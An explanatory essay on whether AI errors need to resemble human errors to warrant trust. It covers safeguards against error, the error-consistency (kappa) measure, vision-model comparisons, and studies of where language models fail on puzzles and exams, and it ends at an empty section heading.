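# Should AI errors have to resemble human errors before we trust AI systems?

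## What would it mean for an AI system to fail as people do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make mistakes, as people do, but often where people would not look for them. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for anyone to see. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have advised users to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza. Some researchers conclude that AI would be easier to trust, and safer to use, if its errors looked more like human errors. Critics answer that human errors are also varied and often hard to predict. They consider it more important how often a system fails, how badly, and whether anyone notices.

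### The argument from safeguards

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders begin with ways societies already cope with error. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Accountants use double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two accounts so that the totals have to agree, and appeals courts correct the errors of lower courts.

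Each of these works on people because it guards against mistakes they tend to make. A clerk who mistypes a figure in one account is unlikely to make the matching slip in the other. A surgeon may confuse left with right, so hospitals mark the correct side with a pen. They have no procedure for a surgeon who forgets what a leg is, because surgeons don't make that mistake.

Schneier and Sanders name four regularities behind this. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, so most would get calculus problems wrong. Their errors cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake is likely to make another. They make more errors when they are tired or distracted. And they often admit when they are out of their depth, so someone who is bad at calculus will probably answer some questions with "I don't know". Other people can use each regularity to prevent or catch errors, for example by keeping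 a person away from certain work, rechecking everything near a known mistake, or sending someone home to sleep.

LLM errors, as Schneier and Sanders describe them, lack these regularities. They come at seemingly random times and are spread fairly evenly over subjects, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Its tone is equally confident whether the answer is absurd or right. On their account, AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. In practice, this means people can't assume, as they routinely do with each other, that a model that can handle something difficult can also handle the simple things underneath it. In their example, a firm that wants business advice from a model has to check both that it handles the causes of profit correctly and that it won't forget what money is.

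Schneier and Sanders give examples of all this but don't measure it, and they were writing about the models of January 2025. Even good examples can't settle the empirical question of whether errors are really spread so evenly.

They draw two proposals from this contrast. The first is to build models that make more human-like mistakes. They point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Developers could use something similar to penalise a model more heavily for the mistakes that people find least intelligible, though this might not work. The second proposal is to leave the errors as they are and build new safeguards around them. Some safeguards used for people also partly work for models. Having a model double-check its own work helps to an extent, although models can also produce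 plausible-looking explanations for ridiculous answers. Other safeguards have no human counterpart. For example, one can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, but an employee would not tolerate the repetition.

The two authors also concede that some of the weirdness is more human than it looks. Small changes in the wording of a question can drastically change an LLM's answer, and survey researchers find the same thing when they reword an opinion poll. Models tend to give familiar place names when the right answer is an obscure one, which may resemble the human habit of going with whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its own rules are ordinary con tricks, such as pretending to be someone else, while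 others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters, would not fool a person.

This concession weakens the argument more than Schneier and Sanders acknowledge. If a model loses facts in the middle of long documents, its errors follow a pattern rather than occurring at random. People had to discover that pattern by testing instead of knowing it from everyday life, but engineers can now design a check for it. Part of what looks like randomness may be unfamiliarity, which would strengthen the case for new safeguards and weaken the case for making the errors more human.

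### David Cox and the appeal to trust

The argument so far concerns what an organisation can do about errors. An older argument is that people will go on trusting a system if its mistakes are ones that a human would make. Press coverage of research on image recognition attributes this argument to the neuroscientist David Cox, then at Harvard.

The research in question was probably Fong, Scheirer and Cox's *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning* (2017). They used brain scans of one adult viewing 1,386 photographs of natural scenes, and treated a strong response in the visual cortex as a sign that a picture was easy to recognise. They then trained image classifiers with a penalty for every mistake, and a larger penalty for mistakes on pictures that were easy by this measure. Accuracy rose for all four kinds of object they tried (people, animals, buildings and food). Morgan's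 *Brain training*, a trade-magazine feature on the work, puts the gain for a basic classifier at 10% to 30%.

Fong and colleagues describe the resulting decisions as more human-like, but the results they report are gains in accuracy. Those results don't show whether the remaining errors fell on pictures that people also get wrong, or whether any user would have trusted the classifier more. The remark about trust is therefore a reasonable conjecture about psychology, not a finding of the experiment. In later engineering work along the same line, Cox and others built a vision model using recordings from neurons in monkeys' visual systems, according to MIT News.

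In the same press coverage, Cox gave an example of a mistake that humans wouldn't make: Tesla's Autopilot, which partly automates driving, had failed to notice a white trailer against a bright sky. The crash happened in May 2016 and killed Joshua Brown, who had Autopilot switched on when a truck crossed the highway in front of him. But Tesla later wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer, in a statement that appears in e-flux's *Failing to Distinguish between a Tractor Trailer and the Bright White Sky*. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* gives the same account but qualifies it with "seems".

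Cox's example of an inhuman mistake may therefore be one that a human made at the same moment. But a driver who has handed part of the job to a machine could be looking elsewhere, and would then miss a truck for reasons unrelated to white paint and a bright sky. To "fail as people do" can mean at least five things, and whether Autopilot did so depends on which is meant.

### Five senses of "human-like"

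Suppose a bookkeeper and a program each copy the totals from the same box of handwritten receipts. One receipt has a coffee stain across the total, and both enter that total wrong.

In the simplest sense, an AI system fails as people do when it makes an error on the same case as a person. Autopilot's failure resembled the driver's in this sense. The system and the person can still differ in almost any other way.

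A second possible similarity is in difficulty ordering, the ranking of tasks from easiest to hardest for a given person or system. The software could have the same ordering as the bookkeeper and still make far fewer mistakes, because it fails only on the worst receipts. Their orderings would differ if the software shared the bookkeeper's trouble with the coffee stain but also regularly misread neat figures in green ink, which the bookkeeper reads at a glance. The training method of Fong and colleagues pushes towards a human ordering, since it penalizes mistakes on easy pictures the most.

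An AI system and a person can also fail on the same case but give very different wrong answers. If the stained total is 17 and the bookkeeper enters 11, a colleague can see how that happened. If the software enters 4,700, the error is quite different, and so are its consequences for the accounts. Many of the famous failures of image classifiers are striking for this reason. ScienceBlog shows abstract images that computers labelled as a king penguin and an assault rifle, and those particular answers surprise people more than the fact that the computers made an error.

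AI errors can also resemble human errors by coming with the same warning signs. The bookkeeper sees the stain and pencils a question mark beside the figure, while the software enters its figure like any other. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that researchers' best guess for why computer vision systems failed so easily was that, unlike people, the systems of the time could not recognize a confusing scene and look again. The "I don't know" in Schneier and Sanders's list is also a warning sign. A warning sign can reduce the harm from an error by prompting someone to check a figure before it goes into the books.

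Finally, errors can have the same causes. Suppose the software had also entered 11. The bookkeeper misread the price because they expected 11, the shop's usual charge, while the software misread it because the stain hid the top stroke of the 7. Both made the same error on the same receipt, but they may not do so on other receipts. If the same shop issued a clean receipt with an unusual price, the bookkeeper might misread it again while the software read it correctly.

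Causes are the hardest of the five to observe, but probably the most useful for predicting what a system will do on a new case. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of picking the odd one out from photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. With other photographs, the same reliance on background could easily lead the models to pick the starfish, and their answer would then match the human one but have a different cause. Schneier and Sanders liken the effect of rewording a prompt to that of rewording an opinion poll, but these similar symptoms may also have different causes.

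The software and the bookkeeper got the same receipt wrong, but they differ in everything else: 11 against 4,700, a question mark against none, and the green ink. Someone who calls the software's error human-like and someone who denies it could both be right.

Nobody wants AI systems to reproduce every pattern of human error. Fatigue helps make human error manageable because it is predictable, but building a mid-afternoon slump into a machine so that its supervisors knew when to check it would make the machine worse. When people ask for human-like errors, they usually want errors to be more likely on tasks that people find harder, and to come with the warning signs that people show, so that an onlooker knows where and when to check.

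Jagged capability means succeeding at tasks that people find hard while failing at tasks they find easy. The mismatch is older than LLMs. According to ScienceBlog, computers have long beaten people at arithmetic and at remembering large amounts of information, while for decades people were better at recognising dogs, cats, tables and chairs, until neural networks began to close the gap. Jaggedness is relative to a particular ordering of difficulty, so a system with a stable ordering of its own would still look jagged to someone who expected the human one. That expectation is dangerous because it can lead someone who sees the system do a hard thing well to stop checking the easy things.

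### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

"Trust" also has several meanings. Here it means an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will get things right. Some philosophers think real trust involves expecting goodwill, which would rule out most machines from the start, but the weaker sense is enough for this question. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts the system. A clerk whose employer insists on the receipt software relies on it every day but may not trust it at all. Designers can also limit reliance without changing anyone's attitude. According to e-flux, Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while Autopilot was on, and the car gave audible and visual warnings to those who didn't.

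Trust in an AI system is warranted when it matches how the system actually performs on the task at hand. The specific task matters if capabilities are jagged, because an excellent record on one task may then be weak evidence of how the system will perform on a similar one.

Cox's remark and the Schneier and Sanders article make different points, though they can sound alike. Cox predicts that people will keep trusting. Schneier and Sanders are mostly concerned with whether an organisation can catch the errors, which bears on whether reliance is safe and trust warranted. Both could be right, and a system could still keep people's trust while making errors that an organisation can't catch. If its mistakes are forgivable ones that anyone might make, users may go on trusting it through a run of failures that ought to have changed their minds.

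### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

On a demanding reading, the criterion is a necessary condition, so nobody should trust a system unless its errors resemble human ones. Pocket calculators are a problem for this reading. A calculator that fails because a number is too large or its battery is dying does not fail like a person doing sums, yet people trust calculators with good reason. Schneier and Sanders do not hold this view. They propose new safeguards for strange errors, which would be pointless if a system with strange errors could never earn trust. They close by advising people to confine AI to applications that suit its actual abilities, with the consequences of its mistakes in mind, and a system can meet that standard even if its errors are unlike human ones.

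Human-like errors are not sufficient to warrant trust. Software that made exactly the same mistakes as a first-year medical student should not be trusted to run a ward. Cox's remark comes closest to treating human-like errors as sufficient, but it concerns whether people will trust a system, not whether they should. Schneier and Sanders make a narrower claim, that existing systems for correcting mistakes will work on a model's mistakes insofar as they are human-like. That may be true, but those systems might still not catch enough of them.

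On the weakest reading, which is also the easiest to defend, likeness is evidence about a system's errors. A user who knows how people fail has some idea of where a human-like system will fail, and existing checks have a better chance of catching those failures. The strength of this evidence depends on which of the five likenesses is present and on what else the user knows. If a firm has already checked ten thousand of the software's results on its own receipts, knowing that the software resembles a bookkeeper adds very little. Likeness could be most useful for a system that is new to the job and has no record, but it is also hardest to establish there, because showing that two patterns of error agree requires a record of errors to compare.

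## How can human and machine errors be compared?

Comparing human and machine errors requires knowing which cases each got wrong, which overall scores don't show. If a person and an image classifier label the same 100 photographs and each gets 90 right, the person's ten mistakes might all be on blurred pictures and the classifier's ten on sharp pictures of animals in unusual places. They would then have no errors in common, and a reviewer would have to check different pictures to catch each one's mistakes.

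David Green, who studied how people detect sounds, argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual trials as well as average scores. He also expected accuracy to become a poor measure of models of perception once the models got good. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this trial-by-trial approach to compare people with image classifiers. Their measure, error consistency, is how much more often two decision makers are both right or both wrong on the same case than their accuracies alone would lead us to expect.

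### The formula

The calculation starts from observed agreement, the share of cases that both observers get right or both get wrong. This number is misleading on its own because accurate observers agree on most cases regardless of which ones they get wrong. In the example, the person and the classifier agree on 80 of the 100 photographs but share no errors.

The next step is to work out how much agreement chance would produce. If two observers have accuracies p1 and p2 and err independently, they are both right with probability p1·p2 and both wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Expected agreement is the sum:

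expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

For two observers who are each 90% accurate, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences already used it to measure how well two raters agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong.

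With 100 images and ten errors each, κ depends only on how many errors the two observers share:

| Shared errors | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

One shared error gives a κ of 0 because that is the overlap expected by chance. The second observer gets one image in ten wrong, so about one of the first observer's ten errors should fall on an image that the second also gets wrong. A negative κ means that the errors overlap less than they would by chance.

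Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They consider two equally accurate observers, the second of whom sometimes copies the first, so that both are right or both are wrong, and otherwise errs independently. κ is then the proportion of copied responses, so a κ of 0.44 is what one would see if the second observer copied 44% of the time.

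This reading fails when the accuracies differ, because the observers must then disagree on some cases. Observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|. If one observer is 90% accurate and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 70% of cases. Chance alone would produce 58% agreement, so κ can't rise above about 0.29, even if the worse observer gets wrong every case that the better one does. If one observer is perfect and the other is not, κ is always 0.

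### People and image classifiers in 2020

The 2020 study compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image classifiers at the time. The networks had all learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The human answers came from earlier experiments in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair.

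Some of the pictures were ordinary photographs. Others were line drawings, black silhouettes, or "cue conflict" images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a chair with the fur of a dog. People mostly identify cue conflict images by shape, while standard networks mostly use texture. The unusual pictures are useful because people and networks were both about 96% accurate on ordinary ones, which leaves few errors to compare.

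On the cue conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. The study also tested CORnet-S, a network that its developers designed to resemble the primate visual system and that led a ranking of brain-like models. Its κ with people was 0.066, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so its errors were much more like those of another network than those of people.

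Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs were very likely using different strategies. They also noted that the networks' errors were similar to one another, which makes combining several networks less helpful. Shared errors are also a problem when a person checks a machine's work.

The limit on κ accounts for part of the large gap between 0.331 and 0.068. In the accuracy figures for these images, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the shape. By that standard, people were right about 78% of the time on average and ResNet-50 only 18% of the time. If κ used the same scoring, its maximum for people and ResNet-50 would have been about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half of what was possible. The limit did not lower the 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, because the two models were equally accurate.

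The network's errors were still very unlike human ones, since it failed on most of the images that people got right. But the low κ adds little to what the accuracies already show. The silhouettes were a fairer test because the accuracy gap was narrower, with networks right 54% of the time on average and people 75%. On silhouettes, networks that did better on ImageNet also made errors more like people's. There was no such trend on line drawings and cue conflict images, and on ordinary photographs the networks that did better on ImageNet made errors less like people's.

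### What changed with larger models

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches and pictures with added blur or noise, and collected 85,120 responses from 90 people. Some of the models had learned from hundreds of millions of images, compared with roughly one million for a standard ImageNet network.

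Accuracy had largely stopped being the problem. The best models now matched or beat people on most of the image sets, at least when people had only a glance at each picture. Errors had changed less, as five of the models show:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Mean κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.83 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 0.73 | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.71 | 0.281 |
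| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 0.56 | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 0.43 | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models and AlexNet was among the least accurate, yet their κ with people was almost the same. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text, made the most human-like errors. The amount of training data can't fully explain this, since Noisy Student had nearly as much. The pairing with text doesn't fully explain it either, because a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did badly on the altered images.

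The averages also combine two different patterns. On five of the 17 image sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflict images and blurred pictures), more accurate models made more human-like errors. On sketches, the best models' errors matched people's almost as closely as people's errors matched each other's. On the other twelve sets, the gap between models and people stayed large, and more accurate models didn't narrow it.

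People were still more accurate than the models on these five sets, and the models were ahead on the other twelve. This difference may explain part of the split. Improvement brings a model that trails people closer to human accuracy, which raises the limit on κ, but takes a model that is already ahead further away. Klein and colleagues warn of the second effect, in which a network can get a lower κ, and so appear less human-like, merely because it makes fewer mistakes. To avoid this, they recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the proportion of copied responses whatever the network's accuracy.

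*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a vision model more than five times the size of the largest earlier model of its kind. The paper reports the closest match yet to human vision in shape bias, the tendency to classify an image by shape when shape and texture conflict. But shape bias is a property of how a system classifies images, and a system that matches humans on it may not make the same errors.

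Networks that rely more on shape sometimes also make errors more like people's. In the 2020 study, a network that went by shape in 81% of conflicts between shape and texture had an error consistency (κ) of 0.195 with people on those images, compared with 0.068 for one that did so in 21%. But *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on modified images made a ResNet go by shape more often while lowering its error consistency with people. Anyone who claims that a model sees more like a person therefore has to specify which measure improved.

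### How certain are the figures?

κ depends heavily on a small number of images. In the example of 100 photographs, if the observers share four errors instead of five, κ drops from 0.44 to 0.33. A single picture makes that difference, and early studies often reported κ for individual models without saying how uncertain it was.

Klein and colleagues used bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in κ. Thousands of times, they drew a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated κ to see how much it varied. They also simulated pairs of observers with a known κ. With 400 trials, 95% of the simulated values fell within a range about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between human–human and human–machine agreement in the 2021 study.

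Their re-analysis of the 2021 data still showed that people's errors are more like each other's than like the models', because this comparison averages over many conditions. The order of the models is much less certain. CLIP again came first, but no model's range was clearly separate from those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, any of the top ten models could have been second by this measure. The difference between 0.206 for ViT-L and 0.208 for ResNet-50 is too small to rank one above the other.

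As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials for each observer, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. The 2020 cue conflict experiment meets the minimum number of trials with 1,280 images, but the line drawing and silhouette experiments used only 160 each. The advice is also hard to follow when evaluating a very good system, because there are few errors to compare if the system rarely fails on realistic cases.

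Another weakness of earlier comparisons is that they averaged results from easy images with results from nearly unrecognisable ones. To address this, the most recent comparison, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), reuses the 2021 images but groups the alterations by how much they reduced human accuracy. It excludes the group in which people were guessing, because there is no human pattern to match.

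CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design, when the alterations were mild, but less human-like errors when they were severe. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, were the most consistently human-like, but people still agreed with each other more than with almost any model. The vision-language models tested were versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, so the result may not apply to current chatbots that accept images. Other researchers have adapted κ to compare the answers of language models.

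### What κ leaves out

κ records only whether each answer was right or wrong. If a person and a classifier both fail on a photograph of a bear, it makes no difference to κ whether they both answered "cat" or one of them answered "book". Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who fail the same question may simply have found it hard, but two who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding.

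Their alternative, misclassification agreement, applies the same formula only to the cases that both observers got wrong, and measures how often they gave the same wrong answer. Suppose the person and the classifier get the same five cases wrong and give the same wrong label on four of them, where chance would predict one. Observed agreement is 0.8, expected agreement is 0.2, and misclassification agreement is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. An estimate from only five cases would be very unreliable.

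The two measures often diverge. Xu and colleagues found many pairs with high κ and low misclassification agreement, mostly on badly degraded images, where both observers failed on the same pictures but guessed differently. The 2026 comparison found nearly the opposite on mildly altered images. κ between models and people was clearly below the human level, while several models came near the human level of misclassification agreement. These models failed on different pictures from people, but when both failed on the same picture, the same false resemblance often misled them.

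κ also doesn't measure how serious an error is. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) sorts mistakes in written descriptions of images by kind. An older model mistook a doorway for a mirror, and Google's Gemini mistook a lamp for a second gun. Both are recognition errors, and κ would count each as one wrong answer, but a security guard acting on the second description could do far more harm. The paper also separates objects that a model invents from those that it recognises but fails to mention, as when Gemini left out that a scene was a hospital ward. Someone would have to mark each description as right or wrong before κ could be calculated.

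κ also does not take confidence into account. If the classifier in the example marked nine of its ten errors as doubtful, its κ with the person would be the same as if it had marked none. In the 2021 experiments, people could not express doubt either, because they were instructed to give their best guess if they were unsure. The researchers also showed each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that interfered with further processing, to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass. The experiments therefore left out two things that make human error manageable in ordinary work, the chance to look again and the option of saying "I don't know".

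### Shared errors and shared methods

Error consistency was designed to test whether two systems work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient to conclude that they do. They gave the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that put a list in order in different ways but always produce the same result, so nobody could tell them apart by their output.

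The bookkeeper and the software can also misread the same receipt for different reasons. Some cases, such as photographs taken in thick fog, are hard for almost any method, so shared errors on them raise κ without being evidence of a shared method.

Similar training data is another source of shared errors. The 2021 study compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a CNN of a different design trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. On line drawings, the first ResNet-50's κ was 0.68 with VGG-16 but only 0.10 with the second ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on a texture that happens to go with a label.

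The claim that shared errors are necessary is plausible but needs two qualifications. The first is that some errors are random. If two clerks follow the same procedure and make only random slips, their errors will overlap no more than those of strangers. People don't always give the same answer when they see the same picture twice, so even a perfect copy of someone's method would not reproduce all of that person's mistakes. This is one reason to judge a model against the agreement between people rather than against a κ of 1.

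A κ of 0 also doesn't prove that two sets of results were produced in different ways. Suppose a bookkeeper misreads one receipt in ten, then buys stronger glasses and rereads the same receipts without a mistake. The two sets of results agree on 90% of the receipts, which is the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies, so κ is 0 even though the bookkeeper reads receipts in the same way as before.

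## Do language models err where people err?

In most tests using sums, word puzzles, exam questions and everyday reasoning, language models do better on the questions that people find easier. Their errors are therefore not as scattered as Schneier and Sanders describe. If they were, a model would do about as well on questions that most people miss as on questions that most people get right. However, what is hard for models is often only loosely related to what is hard for people, and models fail some questions that almost anyone could answer.

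### Easy tasks in 2024 and since

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published an early large comparison, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, in Nature in 2024. They tested models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model from the scientific community. The tasks came from five domains (addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and transformations such as rewriting a date) and ranged from easy to very hard for people. For example, an anagram of "electroluminescence" counted as very hard, and one of "yummy" as much easier.

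The models did worse on tasks that people consider difficult, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release on the study. But they also made mistakes on simple tasks, so there was no "safe zone" in which a user could stop checking. The newest models of the time had improved on hard tasks but hardly at all on easy ones, which widened the gap between what they could do and what people would expect. They were also much more likely to answer wrongly than to decline, and unlike people, they did not decline more often as tasks got harder.

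This finding doesn't show that models' errors are random. A model's failure rate can closely track how hard people find a task, and the model will still have no safe zone if it fails one easy task in twenty. Perfection on easy tasks is also a strict standard that people don't meet.

Zhou and colleagues collected examples from four models that came out too late for the paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" correctly but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which doesn't use the same letters. Zhou and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They picked pairs in which a model solved a hard task and failed an easy one, so the examples show that such failures still happened but not how often.

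*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a later, more systematic test of models, including "thinking" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers changed well-known maths and logic puzzles so that the solution became trivial. Models that excelled at the originals tended to fail the trivial versions, often in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. These failures would look bizarre to someone who expects easier questions to get better answers, but they follow a pattern, since they occur on questions that resemble famous ones.

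### Dutch word puzzles

The most recent models do much better on easy questions, at least in one test that allows a direct comparison. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents Dutch puzzles that each give three clues to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession all lead to *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, the name of the drink and the Dutch word for "lawyer". Nine native speakers supplied three answers for each of the 200 test puzzles and got 54% right on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, got 88.8% right at its highest reasoning setting.

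The table shows how often four of the 25 models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three human answers were correct. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of each model's errors that fell on the 43 puzzles with no correct human answer. Those puzzles make up 21.5% of the total, so the share would be 21.5% if a model's errors were spread evenly across all the puzzles.

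| Model | No human correct (43 puzzles) | One correct (47) | Two correct (53) | All three correct (57) | Share of errors on the 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct | 4.3% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 53% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people who tried them failed. More than half of its errors were on those same puzzles, so someone who checked only its answers to them would catch a large share of its mistakes, though far from all. The 72.5% is weaker evidence of a difference from people than it seems, because only three people tried each puzzle. If all 200 puzzles had been equally hard, about 19 would still have gone unsolved by chance.

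Fietje 2 Instruct, a small Dutch model, erred almost evenly across easy and hard puzzles, as Schneier and Sanders would predict. This is weak evidence of how it handles difficulty, because it failed 93% of the puzzles and so had to fail easy and hard ones alike.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, missed 22% of the puzzles that all three people solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed under 5%. Newer models improved on this task at the easy end as well as the hard end, contrary to the pattern of 2024, but there is still no level of difficulty at which they make no errors.

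### Problems that trip up both

Model errors look strange partly because models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people are too. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one scenario, a pot of soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models did well on this. When the soup was on the table, both often failed to choose "colder".

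Changing other irrelevant details had similar effects. Anything north of Ali, whether Chicago or a painting, is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. But both people and models did better on such questions when they were about distant places, such as cities, than when they were about nearby objects, such as paintings. People answered 64% correctly for distant places and 58% for nearby objects.

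Overall, people chose the expected answer 71% of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan compared human and model accuracy across 22 combinations of scenario type and question format. For gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open model, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because gemma-4-12b was the best-fitting of the 46 models and the comparison used averages over whole categories. Within a category, the difficulty of individual questions for people correlated only moderately with their difficulty for models.

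The human errors came from more than carelessness. In a second group of 70 people, those who saw a question again after getting it wrong tended to repeat the error, and some defended their answer. But a few of the questions are open to dispute. Soup on a table would normally cool whether or not anyone touched the stove, and a reader might reasonably assume that the stove was mentioned for a reason. Some of the errors that people and models share may come from a sensible guess about what the question means.

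Language models also err like people on sentences that lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Many readers come away believing that the man hunted the deer, which the sentence doesn't say. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested people and models from five families on 456 sentence-question pairs, with ten human participants for each pair.

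People averaged 95% on simple questions about the sentences but only 37% on questions that targeted the misreading. The strongest model, o1-preview, averaged 78%. Changes that helped people, such as reversing the two halves of the sentence or replacing the deer with a child, whom a man is unlikely to hunt, also tended to help models. Within each family, the larger models came closer to the human ranking of individual items.

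### Where the orders of difficulty come apart

In the New York Times Spelling Bee, players make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 58 of these puzzles to 39 configurations of three model families: Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. They compared the words the models missed with how often human players found those words, using data from 10,000 players per puzzle.

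Words that people found hard were somewhat harder for the models too. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.28 and 0.42. But some common words were strong exceptions. About 91% of people found "data", while the models missed it 94% of the time. The same happened with "papa", "ammo" and "illicit". Tuck and Verma suspect that models are less likely to produce words with unusual letter patterns, even words they have learned well, but did not test this.

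These miss rates come mostly from weak models. Thirty of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, the best of which found only 23% of the valid words. GPT-5-mini found 68% at its best but accounts for only three configurations. The human success rates may also be inflated, because players could use hints. The list of words is still good evidence that a model can miss words that are familiar to people, but it is weaker evidence about how often a strong model would miss "data".

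Exams provide much better records of what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used about 4,200 questions from an American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, a college admission test. Test developers had already measured each question's difficulty on real students. The researchers showed more than 20 models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it.

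The models' estimates of difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the student data.

Judging what students find hard is a different skill from answering the questions, and a brilliant mathematician may be a poor judge of what confuses a teenager. Li and colleagues therefore also measured which questions the models themselves got wrong. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

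P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, in this case a language model, and β is the difficulty of the question. A question that many models miss gets a high β. The ranking by β matched the students' ranking even less closely than the models' estimates had, partly because almost every model correctly answered many of the questions that students found hard, which makes those questions difficult to rank.

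Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no relation between how hard exam questions were for people to mark and how hard they were for models. The analysis combined 890 results from earlier studies in which models marked children's short written answers to the same ten questions. Hardy measured difficulty for people by how well human markers agreed with each other. Difficulty for models was measured by how well their scores agreed with human scores, using a variant of κ that gives more weight to large differences. Some questions that human markers found easiest to score were among the hardest for models.

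The estimated effect of human difficulty was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Ten questions are too few to rule out a modest relation in either direction. There is also good reason to expect a mismatch, because human markers tend to disagree when the marking guide is vague, whereas a model can also make errors on a child's phonetic spelling, which an adult reads without trouble.

### A distraction in an economics exam

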